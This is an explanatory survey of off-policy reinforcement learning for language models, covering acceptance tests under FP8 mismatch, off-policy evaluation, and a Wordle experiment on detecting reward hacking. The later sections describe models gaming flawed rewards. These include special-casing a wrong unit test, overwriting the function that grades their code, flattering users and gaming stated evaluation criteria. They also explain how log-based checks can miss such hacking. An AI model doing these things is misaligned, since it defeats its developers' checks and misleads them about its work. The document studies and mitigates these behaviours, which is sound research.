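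At each step, MIPU saves a checkpoint and computes a candidate update. The training-side gain minus the gap before the update equals J(π_{k+1}) − J(μ_k), which compares the candidate with the policy that generated the responses. MIPU therefore corrects the update using truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2. Liang and colleagues also tried clipping the full ratio between the current policy and the inference engine's old policy, but this clipped far more tokens, and the model did not keep improving.

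The trainer then loads the candidate weights into the inference engine, which writes eight responses to each problem in a validation batch. These responses serve to estimate the remaining part, the gap after the update. Write μ and π for the two versions of the candidate, and w for the whole-response weight π(y | x)/μ(y | x). Since w averages 1 under μ,

$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[wR]=-\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,(R-b)\big],$$

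where b is the average reward of μ on the prompt. The gap is negative when the training engine gives good responses more probability than the inference engine does, or bad responses less. In that case, the inference engine does not deliver everything the training engine promises.

Whole-response weights are too noisy to use directly, so MIPU replaces each one with the geometric mean of its token ratios, as GSPO does. It also replaces R − b with the group-relative advantage. The estimate from n validation responses is

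$$\hat T=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\hat A_i,\qquad \rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

If half the responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If ρ is 1.002 for every correct response and 0.998 for every wrong one, the estimate is −0.002.

MIPU keeps the update if the estimate is at least −c, where c is a small tolerance. Otherwise it restores the old weights in both engines, along with the optimizer's state, which would otherwise retain traces of the rejected gradient. The tolerance starts at 0.001 for the 4-billion-parameter model and falls to zero over the first 100 steps. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose engines disagree more, it falls from 0.004 to 0.001.

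Comparing the deployed policy's accuracy before and after each update is too noisy to detect a typical gain. With 512 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference can be about 3 percentage points, while a run that gains 20 points over 500 updates averages only 0.04 points per update. The gap estimate is much less noisy because it compares two policies on the same responses. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so only the differences between ρ and 1 contribute. If these are typically 0.01, the standard error with 512 responses is about 0.0004.

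### The FP8 experiments

Liang and colleagues tested MIPU with FP8 generation. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,491 mathematics problems and Qwen3-1.7B on 5,759, keeping only problems that the starting model solved some of the time. Each run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
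|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42% | 50.86% |
| GRPO, dropping tokens with a mismatch ratio above 2 | 63.42% | 51.73% |
| GRPO with learning-rate decay | 65.66% | 52.23% |
| Corrected updates without the acceptance test | 65.36% | Not tested |
| Acceptance test without corrected updates | 62.81% | Not tested |
| MIPU | 66.71% | 53.97% |

MIPU scored highest on average for both models. It also remained stable to the end of training, whereas the first three methods peaked and then degraded. Their averages appear to have been measured before the decline, so the final models probably differ by more than the table shows.

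The acceptance test was enough to prevent a collapse on the 4-billion-parameter model, but the model scored lower than with plain GRPO. Liang and colleagues explain that a test can reject bad updates but cannot produce good ones. If most proposals fail, the model stays as it is. The lower score is weak evidence of harm, however, because 1.5 points of the 1.6-point difference from GRPO come from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems.

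Making fewer updates does not by itself explain the stability. Liang and colleagues' control run, which rejected updates at random, collapsed, while the run with the acceptance test did not, even though the control discarded more updates over the period they compared (67.0 percent versus 53.5 percent).

This control matters because noise alone could produce a rejection rate near one half. With a tolerance of zero and no true gap, about half of the estimates would fall below zero by chance. The different outcomes of the two runs are therefore the best evidence that the estimate identifies harmful updates, but with only one run of each, some of the difference could be luck.

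Liang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which required the estimate to be above a positive margin, but it did worse. It rejected too many early updates, and after about 280 steps the run was rolling back persistently. Under FP8, the estimate starts low and rises during training, even as the mismatch between the engines grows. The estimate therefore measures only whether the mismatch favours good or bad responses, not how large it is.

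### Why an accepted update can still be harmful

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that MIPU does not guarantee that the deployed policy improves. The acceptance test covers only the gap after the update. If that gap is zero but the training-side gain is negative, the test accepts an update that makes the model worse. It can also reject an update that improves the model, such as one where the gap is −0.2 points but the other two parts of the decomposition add up to +1 point. A gap that never changes has no effect on improvement, because the decomposition adds it once and subtracts it once, but a strict test would reject every update because of it. This may be why MIPU needs a tolerance early in training, when the estimate is low.

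The length adjustment can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose a correct response has 10,000 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000, and the training engine's total log-probability exceeds the inference engine's by 1.0 for the correct response and 0.5 for the wrong one. The exact weights are 2.72 and 1.65, so the correct response has the larger weight and the pair makes the gap negative. After the adjustment, the weights are 1.0001 and 1.0005, so the wrong response has the larger weight and the pair makes the estimate positive. The adjusted estimate also isn't in units of accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.001 does not mean a tenth of a percentage point.

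The test also adds a lot of computation. If the validation batch is as large as the training batch, every step generates twice as many responses. At a rejection rate of 53.5 percent, each accepted update requires 2/0.465, or about 4.3, batches of responses. The trainer must also transfer the weights after every update, so it can't easily overlap generation and training. This could cancel the savings from FP8, and the experiments do not show whether the test is worthwhile for models larger than 4 billion parameters.

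Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPRO*, try to avoid this cost by predicting the deployed policy instead of sampling from it. They start from the probabilities μ₀ that the inference engine recorded during generation and assume that an update changes both engines' logits by the same amount:

$$\hat\mu_\theta(v)\;\propto\;\mu_0(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_0(v)}.$$

Here v is a possible next token, and π₀ is the training engine's policy at the time of generation. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the inference engine gives the first a probability of 0.62 while the training engine gives it 0.60. If an update raises the training engine's probability to 0.66, the inference engine's predicted probability is 0.68.

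The prediction is exact before the first update and becomes less accurate as the weights change. Wang and colleagues enlarged a recorded update, measured the inference engine's actual probabilities, and found that the prediction errors grew with the size of the update. EPRO therefore shrinks updates at positions where the training engine's probabilities have changed a lot across the whole vocabulary. The size of this change identified the least accurate predictions better than the sampled token's ratio did.

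On seven mathematics benchmarks, EPRO averaged 36.7 percent with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 31.4 percent for score centering with PPO-style clipping. With the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, EPRO averaged 39.1 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for plain score centering. Wang and colleagues did not compare EPRO with MIPU. EPRO needs no extra responses during the updates, but it has no test for detecting a bad update after making it.

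### Which policy and which checkpoint to score

Even a developer who can't test every step needs sound tests of the whole run, and these must use the policy that users will get. MIPU treats the engine that generates the training responses as the deployed one, but a developer might generate in FP8 to save compute and later serve the model in BF16. The acceptance test would then check a policy that no user sees. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) similarly recommends measuring the KL divergence from the BF16 version and looking for changes in expert routing whenever a faster inference setup changes the model's outputs.

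Training reward cannot replace these tests. Verma describes a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares three reward functions on a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In one set of runs, the function with the highest peak reward (0.358) had the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers in training (20.5 percent), because it gave some credit to wrong answers in the right format.

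A test of stability has to continue after the score peaks. When Bai and colleagues refreshed the sampling policy only every 64 updates, their 8- and 32-billion-parameter models collapsed after the peak, which a test that stopped there would have missed. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robot-control benchmark of household tasks, one method's runs reached an average peak of 97.0 percent at closing a dishwasher but ended at 27.2 percent.

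Reporting only the best checkpoint's score hides such declines and lets luck inflate the result. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the developer tests each on 100 independent episodes. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 59 percent. *BiGym 2.0* instead reports the mean of the last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance. Averaged over nine tasks, the best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher than this mean, depending on the method, partly because of luck and partly because true performance declined.

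Another sound rule is to choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does this for agents that work in a computer terminal, and points out that a method that deteriorates later can still get credit for its best earlier checkpoint. This approach is fair for comparing the best model each method produces, but it doesn't show which method is stable. Comparing methods after a fixed number of updates is a better test of stability, and Bai and colleagues used a fixed number for their benchmark scores.

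Choosing a good checkpoint does not require many reliable labels. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 39 runs with nine checkpoints each, using a proxy score in place of true accuracy. The checkpoint with the highest proxy score was on average 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Checking 64 answers per run, about seven per checkpoint, and using the results to correct the proxy scores reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

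An acceptance test also uses its validation data to select updates hundreds of times per run, so the final score should come from problems used in neither training nor the acceptance test. As a precaution, *ReForge* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a video-streaming algorithm, tests each candidate under a different random seed from the one used to design it. Some leakage remains because the language model can read the test scores of earlier candidates and adapt later ones to them.

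### Seeds, mean@16 and pass@16

Two runs with the same settings can end differently because the random seed changes the order of the problems and the sampled responses. Jayadas and colleagues ran each of their three reward functions with three seeds. After at most 180 steps, the reward for exact matches alone came last with every seed. In the longest runs, of about 310 steps, its score rose from 24.9 to 31.8 percent and passed one of the other two. The order of those two depended on the seed. The researchers could therefore have drawn different conclusions from a single run or a shorter one.

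Reported error bars often leave out some of the variation that comes from training. The standard deviations in EPRO come from three evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) repeats the reinforcement learning with three seeds, but all three runs start from the same fine-tuned model, so variation from the earlier fine-tuning is not included.

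Three runs also give only a rough estimate. *Residual Advantage* (2026) warns that the standard deviation over its three seeds is not a confidence interval. With three runs and roughly normal scores, a 95 percent interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. In one of Bai and colleagues' settings, GRPO's score on AMC23 had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three seeds. MIPU's results have no repeated seeds or error bars, so its 2.3-point lead over GRPO on the larger model is less certain than the difference between stable and collapsing runs.

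The number of test problems matters too. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500 samples. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent samples and 2.2 with 500.

For small, hard benchmarks, a common solution is to sample 16 responses per problem. *Mean@16* is the share of all these responses that are correct, and *pass@16* is the share of problems with at least one correct response. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the expected values for that problem are

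$$\text{mean@16}=p,\qquad \text{pass@16}=1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

A model that solves every problem 20 percent of the time has a mean@16 of 20 percent and a pass@16 of 97 percent. A model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest scores 20 percent on both. Mean@16 is closer to what a user gets from a single answer, while pass@16 measures how many problems the model can still solve at least once in 16 attempts. Training can raise mean@16 and lower pass@16 if the model becomes more reliable on familiar problems but stops finding rare solutions to others.

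The best setting can depend on the measure. When Bai and colleagues compared learning rates for GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the highest pass@16 on AIME 2024, while 10⁻⁵ gave the highest mean@16. MIPU's results include an average over 16 responses for the two smallest benchmarks but no pass@16, so they do not show whether its gains came with a loss of rarer solutions.

With exactly 16 responses, pass@16 is either 0 or 1 for each problem, which makes it noisy on a benchmark of 30 problems. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) reduces the noise by drawing n = 128 responses per problem and calculating the chance that a random subset of k would include a correct one:

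$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where c is the number of correct responses. A problem with 4 correct responses out of 128 then contributes 0.42 to pass@16, whereas a single draw of 16 would record it as either solved or unsolved.

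## Judging a new policy from an old policy's logs

All of these tests need fresh responses from the new policy. Running an untested policy can be expensive or dangerous, for example if it chooses a patient's treatment. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by using logged rollouts of an older policy to estimate how well the new one would do. It uses the same importance weights as off-policy training, so it also breaks down when the two policies differ too much. A Wordle experiment from August 2026 tested whether this breakdown could reveal that a policy had learned to exploit its reward.

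### The weighted estimate and its lower bound

Let μ be the old policy that produced the logs and π the new one. Each logged episode i has a return R_i, which is its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimate of the new policy's average return is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad X_i=R_i\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where a_{i,t} is the action at step t of episode i and s_{i,t} is the situation in which the old policy chose it.

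A developer deciding whether to deploy π also needs to know how far to trust this number. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derived a lower bound on J(π) that holds with any chosen confidence, in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Occasional enormous values of X_i make a useful bound hard to obtain. In one of their tests, in which a simulated car had to drive out of a valley, the average X_i over 100,000 episodes was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. A standard inequality that allows for such values gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, although the return can't be negative.

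Thomas and colleagues replace every X_i above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y_i = min(X_i, c), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here Ȳ is the average of the capped values and s_Y is their standard deviation. A high cap c makes the last term large, while a low cap reduces the average too much. The method chooses c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires the cap to be chosen independently of the data used for the bound. For the car, the best cap was around 100, and the bound was 0.154 at 95 percent confidence.

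Even a good bound can need a lot of data. In a simulator built from a large company's website data, the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. Each episode had 20 steps, and at each step the policy chose between two classes of advertisement. It took 2 million logged episodes to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better.

### Why both fail when the new policy leaves the logs

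The logs contain no episodes with actions that the old policy never took. If the new policy earns reward in such episodes, the estimate is too low on average by exactly the amount they would have contributed. The lower bound remains valid because returns are never negative, but it stops being useful. A policy that took a new action in every episode would get a bound below zero, however good it was.

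Actions that are merely rare in the logs cause almost the same problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate generally needs about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. By this rule, 2,000 episodes are enough for a divergence of up to about 7.6. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 20 over 1,000 tokens, which would require nearly 500 million episodes.

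A common variant divides by the total weight instead of by n:

$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where w_i is the importance weight of the whole episode. This *self-normalized* estimate is less noisy and always lies between the lowest and highest logged returns. It therefore looks plausible even when the logs contain almost no information about the new policy, and it can be too high as well as too low.

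### Certified policies in a game with 156 words

With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether an estimate fails because of poor coverage or inaccurate probabilities. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, removed the problem of inaccurate probabilities by using a game with only 156 possible words, which made every importance weight exact. The player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks one that belongs elsewhere in the word.

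All the policies started from the same model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on games played by a rule-based solver. Roussel trained the faithful policy with GRPO, mainly rewarding solved games. The drifted policy used the same reward but a different random seed, a higher sampling temperature and a stronger KL penalty. To count as benign, it had to solve at least 85 percent as many games as the faithful policy. It solved 55 percent of its games, and the faithful policy solved 58 percent. The two had almost the same graded quality, a score that is higher when the player needs fewer guesses.

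Training a reward-hacking policy requires a flawed reward that still looks reasonable. Roussel accepted a proxy reward only if the faithful policy scored at least 1.5 times as much as random play and the proxy's correlation with graded quality was at least 0.30. A proxy that rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones passed, with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67, but one that rewarded only yellow tiles failed. Roussel then classified a trained policy as reward-hacking if its proxy score was higher than the ancestor's and its graded quality was lower.

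Seven attempts to produce a hacker with GRPO failed. In the early attempts, exploiting the proxy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than playing well, and some of these runs produced better solvers. Roussel then summed the proxy reward over turns, which made longer games earn more and raised the gap to about 1.2. In the sixth attempt, the average game grew to six turns during training but was back to 3.75 by the end. Removing the KL penalty in the seventh attempt did not produce a hacker either. These runs show that an exploitable reward does not always lead to hacking, but longer runs or other seeds might have ended differently.

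Roussel therefore built the hackers by fine-tuning the ancestor on games played by a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. Two of them solved only 12.5 and 24 percent of their games. A third learned from a player that collected tiles for about four and a half turns and then tried to solve the puzzle. It would have looked like an improvement if judged only by the share of games solved, which rose from the ancestor's 53.0 percent to 64.5 percent, but graded quality fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

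An earlier candidate, whose teacher collected tiles for four turns, had also passed the test, with quality falling by 0.051. Roussel then found that the policies had played different secret words. When two more models trained with the same recipe played the same words as the ancestor, quality changed by −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel withdrew the certification.

The third hacker's fall of 0.038 is smaller than the one that disappeared, and it comes from one trained model and 200 games. Using the same secret words for both policies makes the result more credible, and so does the pattern it fits, in which quality hardly changed with the four-turn teacher and fell by 0.119 with a five-turn teacher.

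### What the logs revealed

Roussel logged 2,000 games played by the faithful policy, replacing its choice with a random word 15 percent of the time. Every word then had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001, so the logging policy could choose any word. The ratio for a single guess could still reach about 1,000, though, and the product over six guesses could exceed 10¹⁷.

Before seeing the results, Roussel decided to trust an estimate only if the effective sample size (ESS) divided by the number of logged games was at least 0.05. For each policy, the table shows the proxy score measured by running it, the self-normalized estimate from the logs, and this normalized ESS. The last column gives the share of the policy's chosen words that had only the minimum probability under the logging policy.

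| Policy | Quality compared with ancestor | Measured proxy | Estimated proxy | Normalized ESS | Share at exploration floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Similar | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Sixth GRPO attempt | Similar | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Degraded policy | Lower | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Improved policy | Much higher | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Withdrawn candidate | Similar | 0.563 | 0.504 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
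| Hacker solving 24% | Lower | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker solving 64.5% | Lower | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hacker solving 12.5% | Much lower | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The estimate was accurate to within about 0.015 for the three policies above the threshold. It also correctly ranked the degraded policy below the faithful one, whose proxy score was 0.396, so a developer could have rejected the degraded policy from the logs alone.

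All three certified hackers had an ESS that rounded to 0.00, so each estimate was based on the equivalent of fewer than 10 games. But the improved policy, which Roussel made by training the ancestor on more games played by the rule-based solver, also fell below the threshold. The withdrawn candidate had an ESS of 0.00 although its quality had not changed. A low ESS therefore indicated that a policy had moved away from the logs, whether or not it had become worse.

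Three of the estimates with ESS below the threshold were still within 0.02 of the measured score. But the estimate for the hacker that solved 24 percent of its games was too low by 0.122, which would have suggested that its proxy score had fallen when it had risen. Without running the policies, a developer could not have known which of these estimates to trust.

Even an accurate estimate of the proxy would not have exposed the hackers, because improvement and hacking both raise the proxy. One hacker solved only 12.5 percent of its games, but the estimate for it matched the measured score to three decimal places and made it look much better than the faithful policy.

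### Six diagnostics and the exploration floor

A diagnostic might separate hackers from benign policies only because the hackers have moved further from the old policy. Roussel therefore compared the hacker that solved 64.5 percent of its games with a benign policy whose importance weights had about the same variance. This benign policy was the drifted policy at a temperature of 0.8, and its graded quality was higher than the faithful policy's.

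Roussel computed six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the logs: ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight held by the top 1 percent of games, the largest weight, the variance of the weights, and the proxy estimate. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to separate the two policies, and its correlation with the gap between estimated proxy and estimated quality had to exceed its correlation with the variance by 0.15. None passed. ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value when it needed 0.50. That correlation is itself doubtful, because the gap was estimated with the same unstable weights.

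Three diagnostics, including ESS, did separate the two policies perfectly, but possibly only because the policies were poorly matched. If V is the variance of the weights and m their average, the normalized ESS is 1/(1 + V/m²), so two policies with equal variance can have different ESS only if their average weights differ. The true average is always 1, so a much lower average in the logs means that the logs contain too few of the games that the new policy would typically play. The hacker was probably still further from the logs than its control.

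The share of words at the exploration floor looked more promising. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies, 0.12 for the degraded one and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. It also separated the improved policy from the hackers, because the improved policy mostly chose words that were plausible under the faithful policy, even though it played very differently from that policy overall.

Roussel calls this a candidate pattern and not a hacking detector, because it could fail for a hacker that exploits the reward using familiar words or for a good policy that prefers unfamiliar ones. Roussel built neither kind of policy and doesn't know whether they can exist. The withdrawn candidate comes close to the second kind, since its floor share was 0.12, the same as the degraded policy's, but it lost no quality. The signal may therefore detect the habit of collecting yellow tiles more than the harm that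 habit does. All the hackers also learned from scripted players using the same proxy, and each off-policy result comes from a single seed.

### Why hackers tend to leave the logs

There is a theoretical reason to expect low ESS from a successful hacker. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, which for whole games takes the form

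$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here ΔJ is the change from the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, and r is the correlation between the rewards. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the variance of the exact importance weights. As the number of samples grows, the normalized ESS approaches 1/(1 + χ²), a well-known result described in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020).

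Suppose r is 0.67, as for the yellow-tile proxy, and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation while true quality falls. The inequality then requires χ² to be above 1.8, which means an ESS below about 0.36. If the proxy rises by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the ESS only has to be below 0.93, so a mild hack can still have a high ESS. A high ESS can therefore rule out a hack with a large proxy gain, but a low ESS is not enough to confirm one because a much better policy can also have a large χ².

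In practice, ESS is estimated from a limited sample. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the usual formula depends on so many assumptions that it is hardly a reasonable approximation.

### The same failure in full-size models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same ambiguity with open-ended text. They logged Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 prompts and used them to evaluate other policies. The normalized ESS was 0.7 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.6 percent for the same 70B model with a different system prompt, and 0.4 percent for a policy designed to be unhelpful. A copy of the logging policy should have had a normalized ESS of 100 percent, but it had only 26 percent because the recorded probabilities were unreliable.

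They then smoothed the weights, which raised the ESS above 80 percent for every policy. But the estimates still ranked 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but doesn't add responses missing from the logs. Only 19 percent of the logged responses fell in a region that covers 90 percent of what the 405B model typically writes. A high ESS is therefore reassuring only if it comes from the original weights.

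### What a low effective sample size justifies

A low ESS is a reason to test the new policy directly, but it doesn't show that the policy is hacking or justify rejecting it. Rejecting every policy below Roussel's threshold would have discarded the best player in the experiment along with the hackers. If the budget doesn't cover testing every candidate, the floor signal might help a developer decide which to test first.

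More elaborate estimators do not remove the need for new data. A *doubly robust* estimator starts with an automatic judge's scores for the new policy's responses and corrects them using the judge's errors on old, human-graded responses. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that this correction uses importance weights, so it nearly vanishes when most weights are close to zero. They instead give more weight to old responses that are close in meaning to the new ones. This saves human grading, but the new policy still has to generate responses. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes simulating the new policy's episodes with a model of the environment learned from the logs. That model has to extrapolate when the new policy takes actions that are rare in the logs.

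For most language models, grading new responses costs much more than generating them. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend generating fresh responses and scoring them with an inexpensive judge calibrated on a small set of trusted grades. This method ranked 94 percent of policy pairs correctly. The calibrated judge still overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they also recommend checking the judge against 50 to 200 trusted grades for each new policy. If the policy can act on real systems, its first direct test can take place in a sandbox. The test must also measure quality in enough detail, since a count of solved games would not have exposed the hacking policy, which solved the most.

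## Recontextualization: an alignment method that trains off-policy by design

In Roussel's Wordle experiment, reinforcement learning never produced a policy that exploited the flawed reward, but large language models do sometimes learn to exploit flawed rewards in training, which researchers call *specification gaming*. Developers often can't fix this by improving the reward, because they know it has a flaw but not how to remove it. For example, models that predict human preferences tend to reward flattery because they learned from the judgements of people who liked it.

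*Recontextualization* changes the prompt and leaves the reward as it is. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages the shortcut, and the trainer updates the model as if it had written them under a prompt that permits the shortcut. Because the two prompts differ, every update is off-policy by design. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that the method reduced four kinds of misbehavior.

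### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

The developer first guesses what the reward might wrongly reinforce, such as deception. The model then answers a sampling prompt x_g, which is either the plain request or the request with a warning, such as to be honest with the user. The reward function scores the answers as usual. Before computing the update, the trainer replaces x_g with a training prompt x_t, which might tell the model to lie to the user.

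If an answer is honest, the model learns to be honest even when the prompt allows lying. If a deceptive answer earns a high reward, the model learns to lie when told to, which should do less harm than learning to lie unprompted.

*Inoculation prompting*, a similar method, also trains with a prompt that asks for the bad behavior and removes the request afterwards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning in a number puzzle where the model can cheat by editing the file that tests its solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with a hint about the loophole in the training prompt, but almost never at test time without the hint. Unlike in recontextualization, the models also generated their training answers with the hint in the prompt, so the prompt did not make the training off-policy.

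### Why an exact importance weight would undo the method

With no policy lag and no engine mismatch, the importance weight of a response y is

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_t)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_g)}.$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 percent of its answers under the sampling prompt and would misbehave in 60 percent under the training prompt. If we treat all good answers as one response and all bad answers as another, a bad answer has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a good one has a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

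In other off-policy training, multiplying by the exact importance weight corrects the update. In recontextualization, it would give the update for a model that samples under the permissive prompt x_t, where 60 percent of answers show misbehavior, so the method would become ordinary training on that prompt.

A trainer still has reason to correct for lag and mismatch, so it has to separate them from the change of prompt. In the notation of Qwen's analysis, where μ_old and π_old are the inference and training engines' old policies, the change of prompt adds a third factor to the ratio:

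$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_g)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_g)}}_{\text{change of prompt}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_g)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_g)}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}.$$

Clipping can handle the lag, and truncated importance sampling can handle the mismatch. The middle factor, the change of prompt, should stay out of the update, but software built for ordinary training could easily reintroduce it. If the training engine recomputes the old probabilities under x_t and compares them with those the inference engine recorded under x_g, truncated importance sampling will treat the change of prompt as mismatch and partly reverse the method. A filter that rejects whole responses would discard those whose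 probabilities differ most between the two prompts.

### What the uncorrected gap does

A simple calculation shows why the direction of the change matters. Assume positive rewards and no baseline, so each round moves the policy towards the sampling probabilities multiplied by the rewards, as in the analysis by Wang, Chen and colleagues. Let the flawed reward give 1.5 to a bad answer and 1 to a good one, and let the model misbehave 25 percent of the time under a neutral prompt. The other two rates are 10 and 60 percent, as before.

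| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | Current misbehavior under the training prompt | Rate that training moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 25% | 33% |
| Discouraging | Permissive | 60% | 14% |
| Permissive | Neutral | 25% | 69% |

In the second row, the reward still favors bad answers, raising their share from 10 to 14 percent. But the model is learning to give this mix of answers in a context where it used to misbehave 60 percent of the time, so misbehavior there falls.

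The third row reverses the prompts and makes the model much worse. This would happen even with a correct reward. If bad answers earned only 0.5, the target would be 43 percent, still well above 25 percent. The researchers who developed the method saw this when they encouraged misbehavior during sampling and removed the encouragement for the update. The model became a reward hacker despite perfect labels.

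Under GRPO, the pull towards the sampling probabilities disappears because the advantages average zero over the sampled answers. In the same example, the update raises the logit of the bad answer by μ(1 − μ) times the difference in reward, where μ is the rate of misbehavior during sampling. The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.09 under the discouraging prompt and 0.19 under the neutral one, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this simple model, recontextualization only slows the reinforcement of bad answers. Any larger benefit under GRPO has to come from generalization, where the model associates the misbehavior with the permissive prompt and misbehaves less under other prompts.

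### The experiments

The first ICML experiment concerns models that satisfy an evaluation criterion at the expense of quality. Users in the dataset request a task and mention how they will score the result, for instance by counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a judge model picked the best by the stated criterion alone, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the selected answers. A judge then rated, from 0 to 10, how much the trained model gamed the criterion and how good its answers were. The experiment used five training seeds.

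Gaming increased whenever sampling and training used the same prompt, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraged the exploit or warned against it. It fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt. Irrelevant training prompts did not help. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the exact exploit, so developers may not have to foresee each exploit.

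The programming experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. A correct general solution passes two tests, while a solution that special-cases the wrong one passes all three and gets a higher reward. Ordinary training made special-casing more common. Recontextualization reduced it, most when the sampling prompt asked for a general solution and the training prompt asked the model to do anything to pass. It also helped when the researchers trained on a single random answer per problem instead of the best of several, so part of the benefit comes from changing the prompt alone and would appear with any reward.

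In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base in three rounds of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning, using a reward that favored both quality and flattery. Half of the prompts tended to invite flattery, and the rest were ordinary requests. Across three seeds, the recontextualized models were less sycophantic than ordinarily trained ones, matched their quality, and performed no worse on the ordinary requests.

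The remaining ICML experiment is about models that overwrite the function evaluating their code instead of writing correct code, which is essentially the loophole in *Countdown-Code*. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that recontextualization prevented this too.

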